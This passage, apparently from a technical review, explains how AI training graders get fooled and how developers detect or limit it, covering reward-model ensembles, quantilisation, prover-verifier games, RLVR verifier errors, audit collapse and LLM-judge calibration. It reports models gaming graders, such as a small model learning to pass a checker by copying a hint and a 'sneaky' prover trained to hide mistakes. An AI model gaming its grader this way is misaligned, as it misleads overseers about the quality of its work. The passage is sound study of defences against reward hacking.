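If an output fools one grader, a second grader may still catch it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean scoring takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the five. Variance-penalised scoring takes

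mean − λ × variance,

where the variance measures how far the five scores are spread and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies all three to invented scores, with λ at 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Wrong answer that fools one grader | 9, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
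| Excellent answer that one grader misjudges | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Wrong answer that fools every grader | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Under mean scoring, the wrong answer that one grader mistakes for a good one scores higher than the ordinary correct answer. Both cautious rules rank the ordinary correct answer above the wrong one, but also above the excellent one. No rule helps with the last row.

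When Coste and colleagues used the combined scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 replies, final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were accurate, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Mean scoring still led to some overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality.

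Caution also leads to more correct answers being rejected. If graders only accept or reject, worst-case scoring accepts an answer only when all of them do. Suppose five graders each have a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 and make mistakes independently. All five accept 59% of correct answers (0.9⁵) and 0.24% of wrong ones (0.3⁵). This works very well as a filter for someone who will use the accepted answers. For training, though, the panel rejects so many correct answers that its J is 0.59, no better than a single grader's 0.6. A majority vote of the same five would have a J of 0.83.

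Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples, so the models are likely to share mistakes. Barla and colleagues split the preference data into separate parts and trained one policy on each, without a reward model. Their system generates each reply with a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it, after a correction for each policy. If one policy gives a reply 40% and another gives it 1%, the system uses roughly the 1%.

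This improved on ordinary preference training in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The exact form of the method draws a candidate reply from one policy and discards it with a probability that depends on the others, so it takes longer when the policies have little in common. Each policy also learns from less data. Training the policies on separate data can't remove a mistake that all the annotators make, or one that comes from the starting model they all adapt.

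### Why graders that share errors help less

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared mistakes matter. They define a grader's error as its score minus the true quality. If n graders have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent errors (ρ = 0), five graders cut the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to three fifths, as 1.7 independent graders would. A hundred graders with that correlation are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total to two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent graders.

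Error that all graders share doesn't show up as disagreement. If five graders all give an answer 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 3 and all five are wrong by 6. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. All seven judges of the university proofs missed the same circular argument, and combining their scores differently would not have exposed it.

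A developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, but relying on a single stronger judge is risky. If an answer deserves a 5, and the whole panel gives it a 5 but the stronger judge wrongly gives it a 3, the panel appears to share an error of 2. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a judge, because two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

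Errors that graders share do more harm when the developer searches through more candidates. If the errors have no extreme outliers, the highest-scoring of K candidates can have a score that exceeds its true quality by up to about √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises that limit by a factor of √2, which cancels the benefit of halving v.

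Afrin and Shihab also tested whether cautious rules for combining graders' scores beat a plain average. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and panels of up to five graders chose one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The average of all five graders picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the cautious rules (worst-case and variance-penalised scoring) for 13, and the best single grader for 9. Using five graders instead of one clearly helped, but no way of combining them was reliably better than the average.

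This result suggests that choosing graders with different mistakes matters more than the rule for combining them. It doesn't refute Coste and colleagues, because the generator solved only 3% of its attempts, which left few correct answers for any rule to select, and the test involved no training. Afrin and Shihab also cite evidence for varied graders from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that panels whose members already differed before their training as reward models worked better than panels whose members differed only in that training. Errors common to all members remained in both kinds of panel.

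### Sampling from the top fraction

A developer can also limit how strongly the grader's score influences the choice of output. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a method called quantilisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring option. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take or the outputs of a model before training.

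The method limits how often any bad outcome can happen, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution. Rank the outputs by score and keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to q.
2. Sample from the outputs that remain, in proportion to D(a). Their probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each becomes D(a)/q. Every other output has probability 0. No output's probability has risen by more than a factor of 1/q.
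3. Take any set of bad outputs and add up their probabilities. The total is at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 0.01. A million outputs from the base distribution then contain about 100 disasters, and the top 1% is 10,000 outputs. Even if the grader ranks all 100 disasters in that top group, a random choice from the group has only a 1 in 100 chance of being disastrous. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are disastrous or why the grader rates them highly. The same argument works for harms of different sizes. If no output has negative harm, the average harm is at most 1/q times the base average.

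A KL penalty offers much weaker protection than a quantiliser. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from its base distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could produce the disaster 57% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and nearly all of it can come from one outcome.

Picking the best of K candidates has a similar guarantee if K is small. The winner can be disastrous only if at least one candidate is, and the chance of that is at most K times the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is disastrous, the best of 100 will be disastrous less than 1% of the time. At the same base rate, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 12,500 candidates that Coste and colleagues used is disastrous.

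Quantilisation's guarantee protects against rare tricks, but not against bad outputs that are already common, such as a strong generator's subtle mistakes. In the worked example with a stronger generator, 16 of every 100 answers were accepted errors. With a q of 0.01, the guarantee's upper limit is 100 times that rate, which is more than 1, so accepted errors could fill the whole top group.

Quantilisation's bound also weakens when a system applies the method repeatedly. Suppose a harmful plan needs two steps, each with a base probability of 1 in 100, so the whole plan has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately with a q of 0.01 could take both steps every time. The same problem arises in training. If a developer trains a model to imitate the top tenth of its own outputs four times, each time starting from the latest version, an output's probability can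 rise by a factor of up to 10⁴. The original bound holds only if the base distribution stays fixed. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under certain assumptions about costs, and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in a reasonable time.

The practical evidence is limited. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey used recordings of people playing three simple computer games as the base distribution and gave the systems a flawed score in each. In a pinball game, for example, players could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilisers did better than systems trained to maximise the flawed score in all three games, but only one quantiliser, with a q of 0.01 in a game about a hopping robot, did substantially better than imitating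 the human players. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey also shows that limiting bad outcomes doesn't guarantee good performance overall. The score may not measure something valuable that the base distribution usually provides, and selecting by score can then remove it. For example, if a grader rewards short medical advice and one human reply in twenty omits a necessary warning, the top-scoring 1% of replies may all omit it.

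### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The restrictions described so far don't take into account whether the grader can follow an output. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a grader can follow. They first showed that rewarding only correct final answers makes solutions harder to check. As OpenAI models trained this way on school mathematics, their solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

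Their alternative trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller grader, the verifier, on problems with known answers. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

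Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that group of attempts. In the most successful version, the prover's reward is

- v, if v is above zero and the solution suits the role,
- −v, if v is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role,
- −1, if v is zero or less.

A correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than average gets −1, the same as a clumsy wrong one. The sneaky role gives the verifier new mistakes to learn from, so the verifier has to maintain its true negative rate against a generator trained to lower it.

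Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the training used no human verdicts. But the method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, solutions from the sneaky role became harder for people to judge.

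Training worked when pretraining the verifier had taken between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that other settings might have prevented these problems.

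*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of checkable solutions at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of it was avoidable, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model find the answer and another write the explanation.

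Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a small verifier and loses reward if it changes the final answer. The solver answered 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A model trained with the ordinary game answered 22.3% correctly.

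The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the translator's advantage because, as Kim and Lee note, their version of that game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution. They also used old, small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A faithful translator has to pass on the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total here. Training discourages the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but only because the developer knows the right ones. The translation may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so it can help a grader judge the answer without showing how the solver found it.

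Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a single model with an added reward for clear reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning, with the final answer removed, and tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. If both attempts agree, the reasoning counts as clear enough to stand on its own and earns an extra point. When a small Qwen model was trained only for correct answers, this measure fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding the reward raised it while accuracy stayed about the same.

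They got a better result on eight tasks where the model's reasoning had been nearly useless. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 or more examples, its reasoning became much clearer, and accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Clearer reasoning therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when a model starts with poor reasoning and has a better model to learn from. But the second model, GPT-4o-mini, is stronger than the small model whose reasoning it read, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker grader could follow that reasoning. Reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer also scores well on this measure.

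Developers can't assume that a model will produce checkable reasoning just because it is accurate. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to produce less useful reasoning, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both.

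In mathematics, small graders were also better at spotting wrong solutions when these came from models whose reasoning was more useful in this sense. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that small graders can check arithmetic shown in a solution but can't confirm facts they haven't learned. If so, clearer writing widens a grader's competence range only where the grader has the knowledge to check each step.

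### Unusual outputs and ungradable ones

A grader may easily judge an unusual output but be unable to judge a common one. The table shows how each restriction treats four kinds of output.

| Output | KL penalty | Worst-case score | Quantilisation | Prover-verifier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mistake that every grader misses | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Discourages it if the right answer is known |
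| Rare trick that fools one grader | Discourages it | Gives it a low score | Caps how often it occurs | Discourages it once the verifier has learned to spot it |
| Correct, easily checked solution that the starting model rarely finds | Discourages it | Allows it | Caps how often it occurs | Allows it |
| Correct, common solution that a weak grader can't follow | Allows it | Gives it a low score if one grader rejects it | Allows it | Discourages it |

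KL penalties and quantilisation exclude unusual outputs. This helps against tricks that nobody has thought of, but it suppresses discoveries just as much. If a model finds a correct proof of an open conjecture once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million, even though Lean could easily check the proof. A developer with a reliable mechanical check has little reason to accept that limit.

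Disagreement between graders is closer to what a developer wants to exclude, since it often means that at least one grader can't judge the output reliably. Worst-case scoring then penalises correct answers that only the better graders recognise, and these are likely to be the hard ones.

Only prover-verifier training directly penalises a solution for being hard to check. It gives up correct solutions that have no short or simple explanation, unless a translator can find one. It also needs training problems with known answers, which a developer could grade with an answer key. The method is therefore useful for problems without a key, where a developer would have to hope that the generator still writes checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied subjects could achieve this, but they trained only on school mathematics and didn't test it.

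## Detecting outputs the grader cannot judge

Every restriction on the generator either leaves some errors that the grader accepts or rules out some good outputs. A developer might instead leave the generator unrestricted and try to detect the outputs that the grader misjudges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record isn't enough to do this, even though it contains every output, every verdict and every change to the model. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual training loop with a grader that accepts or rejects each attempt.

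### When accepted errors spread

Their grader never changes, and it accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, which is the average reward, but accepted errors earn the same reward as correct outputs. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average reward increases by half, but the share of correct outputs falls from 54% to 45%.

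In the simplest case, a model chooses among three answers to one question: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each answer has its own adjustable weight. Moya and colleagues show that the logarithm of the odds of the error against the correct answer changes at the rate

(1 − p) × (P(error) − P(correct)).

Whichever is more common at the start, the correct answer or the error, gains on the other. A model that starts by giving the correct answer 30% of the time and the error 20% of the time will move towards the correct answer. If those rates are reversed, it will move towards the error.

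A real network uses the same weights for all its outputs, so making one answer more likely also affects others. In that case q grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − r) + q‖h − g‖² > 0,

where g, h and r are the directions in which a change to the weights most quickly raises the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. The term with q in it is never negative. It reflects the fact that a model which produces more accepted errors also learns more from them. The other term can have either sign. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still. An update that favours length then helps the errors most, and the term is positive.

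Moya and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could calculate all of these quantities. At the start of training, the left side of the condition was 4q − 1, so errors should spread if they begin as more than a quarter of accepted outputs. Correctness rose throughout training when q began at 0.1, rose and then fell when it began at 0.3, and fell from the start when it began at 0.5. But this threshold is specific to that task. With q still starting at 0.3, changing only the rejected outputs could make correctness fall early or not at all, so a developer can't predict whether errors will spread from the grader's error rate alone.

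### Why the training record can't reveal them

Suppose a generator learns to write sorting programs, and the tests contain only positive numbers. One customer sorts nothing else, so every accepted program is correct. Another customer also sorts negative numbers, and some of the accepted programs fail on those. The proof compares the training run for each customer:

1. Both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, so their records begin the same.
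2. At each step, the same model gets the same task and writes the same program. The tests return the same verdict, and the training program makes the same change to the model. The records therefore stay identical, however long the runs last.
3. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both customers. It either raises a false alarm for one or misses the errors for the other.

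If the monitor is randomized, its detection rate for one customer equals its false-alarm rate for the other. Better logging wouldn't help, because the record in this proof already includes the model's weights and gradients as well as its outputs.

Knowing that errors exist doesn't make it possible to find them either. The record would also be the same if every correct accepted output were wrong and every wrong one were correct. A monitor's verdict on any accepted output would therefore be true in one case and false in the other. An update that removes errors in one case would remove correct outputs in the other, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without losing correct outputs.

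A small KL divergence limits how much the frequency of errors the grader accepts can change, but not whether it rises or falls. At a divergence of 0.02, for example, the frequency can move by at most 10 percentage points. If training has already made the correct answer more common, the KL penalty undoes some of that progress by pulling the model back towards its starting point.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every definition of correctness consistent with the verdicts, so some monitoring may still work. For example, someone who sees that the customer's request mentions negative numbers, which the tests don't measure, can look for programs that fail on them. The conclusion also holds if the grader sometimes rejects correct outputs. The condition for the spread of errors is less robust because it assumes exact, infinitely small training steps.

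### Correcting training with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. A correction that lowers the probability of the errors found by audits can also make correct outputs less likely, because the same weights produce both. In one simulation, it did so at first. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so any probability the adjusted correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs.

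They prove that errors become rarer and correct outputs more common if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pull of the reward. While those conditions hold and the correction keeps a minimum strength, q after training time t is at most

q(0) × e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. If D is 1 and λκ is 5, the bound settles at 5%.

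Auditing every output would usually cost too much. A developer can instead audit a random sample and weight each error found by one over the output's chance of being selected. If a quarter of outputs are audited, each error counts four times. This gives the right correction on average, though a small sample can push a single update the wrong way.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader accepts and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted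 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

This is a large effect, but the setting was favourable because the task had one trick, the model used it often from the start, and the audits were always correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs also means 250,000 audits in a run that accepts a million. A program can do that many for digits, but experts can't for proofs or legal advice. In a simulation with a fixed set of audited outputs, errors stayed common when the set covered only a small part of them.

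### Whether a grader knows its limits

Audits would take much less work if the grader could flag the cases it can't judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested a closely related ability by having four models from three companies sort 832 conditions that an AI agent must meet into two kinds. A fixed check can settle some conditions, such as keeping logs for 24 months, while others, such as making an adequate disclosure, need a judge.

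The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappa scores of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions taken from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Of 231 such conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 that way.

Among conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly approved a fixed check for only 1% of those in regulations but 71% of those in a working AI agent's rules, the highest share of the four models. All the models made this mistake more often on the agent's rules, perhaps because the agent's rules look mechanical. The mistake is hard to notice because a system that chooses a simple check never passes the case to anyone.

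GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of borderline conditions when Rhodes reworded them without changing their meaning, compared with 7% of clear ones. When only the conditions that all four models called checkable were kept, 97% of those from the regulations really were checkable, but only 83% of those from the agent's rules were.

These figures have weaknesses. Only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, and a language model supplied most of the correct labels for the real rules. The models are also old, although a newer reasoning model did even worse on the agent's rules, at 92%. The four models disagreed with one another about as much on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted as they had before, so the disagreement doesn't come from the labels.

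A judge can also report how confident it is in each verdict. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models choose the better of two chatbot replies and compared their confidence with how often most human annotators made the same choice. GPT-4-turbo matched the annotators 72% of the time, but its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, usually because it was too high. When asked to state its confidence, the much smaller Mistral-7B was off by 41 points, and its answers were no better than chance at separating its good verdicts from its bad ones.

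Jung and colleagues got better estimates by repeating each question with examples of five different people's preferences and measuring how far the answers agreed. This cut the average error to about 10 points for GPT-4-turbo and 8 for Mistral-7B. Most of GPT-4-turbo's improvement remained even when the examples had random labels, so the method seems to work mainly by exposing verdicts that change easily. It can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

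### Grading only the confident cases

Even an inflated confidence score can be useful if a developer tests where to draw the line. Jung and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. People label a calibration set, such as 500 pairs of summaries.
2. Starting from a very high cut-off, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. From this count, the developer calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
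3. The developer lowers the cut-off for as long as that limit stays within a chosen target.
4. On new cases, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches the cut-off. Otherwise it passes the case to a stronger judge with its own cut-off. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

Suppose the target is to be 90% certain that the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of cases above a cut-off. If it disagrees on 12 of 200 such cases, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the cut-off passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the cut-off fails. If only 20 cases lie above the cut-off, it fails even with no disagreements, because the upper limit is 10.9%.

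The researchers tested this on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every case. Accepting only its verdicts with at least 90% confidence met the target in 42% of the splits. A chain of three judges with calibrated cut-offs, starting with Mistral-7B and ending with GPT-4-turbo, met it in 90.8%. The chain gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases, and more than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges.

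The other 44% of cases still need a person or stay ungraded. The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the system judges, so agreement can be much lower on one kind of output. It covers only agreement with annotators, who may themselves miss a subtle error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, add that abstaining can distort a comparison of models. For example, if a judge mostly abstains on hard questions, the model that does best on them gets less credit.

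A more serious problem for training is that the new cases must come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 98% of the confident verdicts in that set concern ordinary outputs, on which the judge agrees with people 95% of the time. The other 2% concern padded outputs, on which it is always wrong. Overall agreement is 93%. Training then rewards padding until it appears in 30% of the outputs that get a confident verdict. Agreement falls to about 67%, although the judge, its confidence and the cut-off haven't changed.

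*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 graders for robots, describes the same weakness in calibrated systems that detect when a robot is about to fail. The calibration holds while the robot's policy stays fixed but weakens if the policy trains against the detector. It can also break without any training, because keeping only the outputs that a grader scores highly changes the mix of outputs. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the right error rate only in the long run, and a generator can learn to exploit the grader before then.

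### How an audit can mislead

Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers keep checking the grader on the generator's latest outputs. This check can still give the wrong result if it measures the grader against something other than what the grader is supposed to judge.

Suppose a program must stay within a memory limit and give the right answer, and the two requirements are independent. The grader checks only the memory limit, with 90% accuracy. Half of the programs give the right answer. The developer audits the grader by comparing its verdicts with whether each program met both requirements.

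A program that breaks the memory limit has failed, and the grader's verdict matches that outcome 90% of the time. If a program stays within the limit, its success depends on its answer. The grader doesn't check the answer, so its verdict matches the outcome only half the time. When a share f of the programs stay within the limit, the overall agreement between verdict and outcome is 0.9(1 − f) + 0.5f.

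| | 50% of programs meet the memory limit | 95% meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the outcome, grader with 90% accuracy on memory | 70% | 52% |
| Agreement with the outcome, perfect memory checker | 75% | 52.5% |
| Agreement with the outcome, grader that ignores memory and always judges the answer correctly | 75% | 97.5% |
| Share of failed programs that break the memory limit | 67% | 10% |

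The generator has learned to save memory and the grader is as good as before, but the audit makes the grader look little better than chance. Even a perfect memory checker would appear to have failed. A grader that does not measure memory use at all would get an excellent result.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, call this on-policy audit collapse. They measure it with AUC, the chance that a grader scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. If w is the share of failures that meet the grader's own requirement,

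AUC = (1 − w) × A + w × B,

where A is the AUC against failures that break the requirement and B is the AUC against failures that meet it. A perfect checker has an A of 1 and a B of 1/2, so its AUC is 1 − w/2 and falls towards 0.5 as the generator masters the requirement.

They observed this on school mathematics problems where the answer had to be correct and in a set format. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, and the share that met both requirements from 30% to 65%. The AUC of a perfect format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52.

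An audit of this kind can also give the worse of two graders the higher score. For engine designs, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a perfect checker of one requirement (A = 1, B = 0.5) with a learned checker (A = 0.966, B = 0.519). The learned checker made some mistakes on its own requirement but captured a little information about the other. Its A is 0.034 lower and its B is 0.019 higher, so it scores better in the audit once w exceeds 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or about 0.64. The actual w was 0.97, and the learned checker scored 0.532 to the perfect one's 0.515. In a separate study of heart-monitoring software, retraining a checker on overall outcomes after a bad audit made it worse at its own requirement in every comparison.

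The remedy is to test the grader with outputs that violate the requirement it is supposed to check. Such outputs become scarce as the generator improves. To find 50 programs that exceed the memory limit, an auditor would have to examine about 75 failed programs at first and 525 later. If the generator stops exceeding the limit altogether, its current outputs can't be used to test whether the grader detects violations.

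An auditor can then add failures saved from earlier versions of the generator and measure AUC on two mixtures with known values of w. If AUC is 0.86 when w is 0.2 and 0.59 when w is 0.8, solving the two equations gives an A of 0.95 and a B of 0.50. This assumes that old failures resemble future ones, and in one test where they didn't, the forecast was off by 0.10. The experiments used small checkers instead of large language models, but the arithmetic applies to any grader that judges one part of a task.

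### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Every audit needs trusted labels. A developer can try to reduce the number it needs by combining a small set of expert labels with many verdicts from a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label 500 others, and the judge's acceptance rate on those is 8 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting that excess from 88% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, and a better judge makes it more precise.

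Dorner and colleagues showed that even unlimited verdicts from a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate a model by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then proved that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge is right about the outputs no more often than the model is right about the tasks, provided both are right at least half the time, so such a judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

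The earlier worked example, in which a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes, shows how far below that limit the saving can be.

| | First generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| TPR and TNR of the grader | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Share of the grader's verdicts that are right | 82% | 76% |
| ρ² | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| Labels needed to match 1,000 labels without a grader | 615 | 985 |

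With the stronger generator, the grader is less accurate than the model it grades and saves 15 labels in a thousand. A grader's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show how few labels it saves. If a generator is right 90% of the time and a grader accepts a random 90% of its outputs, the grader's verdicts are right 82% of the time but save no labels.

This means budgeting for experts to provide most of the audit labels. If a model is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 680 expert labels. Adding a judge that is no better than the model could reduce that to 340 at best. A margin of 1 point would take about 6,100 expert labels without the judge and at least 3,100 with it.

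In tests on two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. In principle, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could cut the number to a quarter, so the limit on this reduction matters less for tasks that are much easier to check than to do.

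Grading without expert labels can do more damage than using them with little benefit. Suppose a judge grades two-option questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge will mark those additional correct answers as mistakes because they differ from its own. Dorner and colleagues show that this completely reverses the ranking, placing the best model last.

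These figures are for estimating average accuracy, and finding a rare error requires a different sample size. If one accepted output in 1,000 uses a certain trick, a random audit must cover about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that uses it. Auditing suspicious outputs more often would find the trick sooner, and weighting each result by one over its chance of selection, as Moya and colleagues do, keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

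### Rescoring with graders never used in training

Expert labels are slow to collect, so developers often use other models as a check. They score the same outputs with the grader used in training and with graders that the generator has never trained against. If the generator has really improved, its scores from all of the graders should rise.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, while another model, the training judge, marked its answers against a list of criteria. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the independent panel. When the training judge credited the model with meeting a new criterion, they counted the credit as mistaken only if all three panel models rejected it. The mistaken share of new credits grew during training on the medical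 questions, as Gupta and Joshi report, and rose from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones.

The judge in those runs was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, and the scores it gave rose until the end of training or very near it. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the model kept improving on that benchmark. Between 15% and 28% of the stronger judge's new credits were still mistaken, but that share didn't grow.

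Two judges may differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to training, so the gap between their scores at any one moment means little. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore scores the generator with both judges every 20 steps and considers only whether the gap widens. A judge that is always 10 points too generous can't widen the gap, but one that is too generous only to long answers can if the answers get longer.

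Wan and colleagues suggest reporting the panel's gain divided by the training grader's gain. If the training grader's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.45 to 0.54, the ratio is 0.3, meaning the panel's gain is 30% of the training grader's. They also advise publishing both gains, because the ratio is unstable when the training grader's gain is small.

The panel will wrongly confirm some of the training grader's verdicts if its members share the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause, such as accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was almost the same. If stronger judges make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, a panel of them probably misses some of what the training judge misses. Rhodes found a clear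 case of this when using a reference judge to confirm which rules a fixed check could settle. The judge's agreement ranged from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, while the share that a check could actually settle stayed the same.

Graders can also share a mistake because they share instructions. In the medical and science experiments, even when the training judge was strong, judges who had the training rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. A panel that uses the training rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, so at least one member should judge without it.

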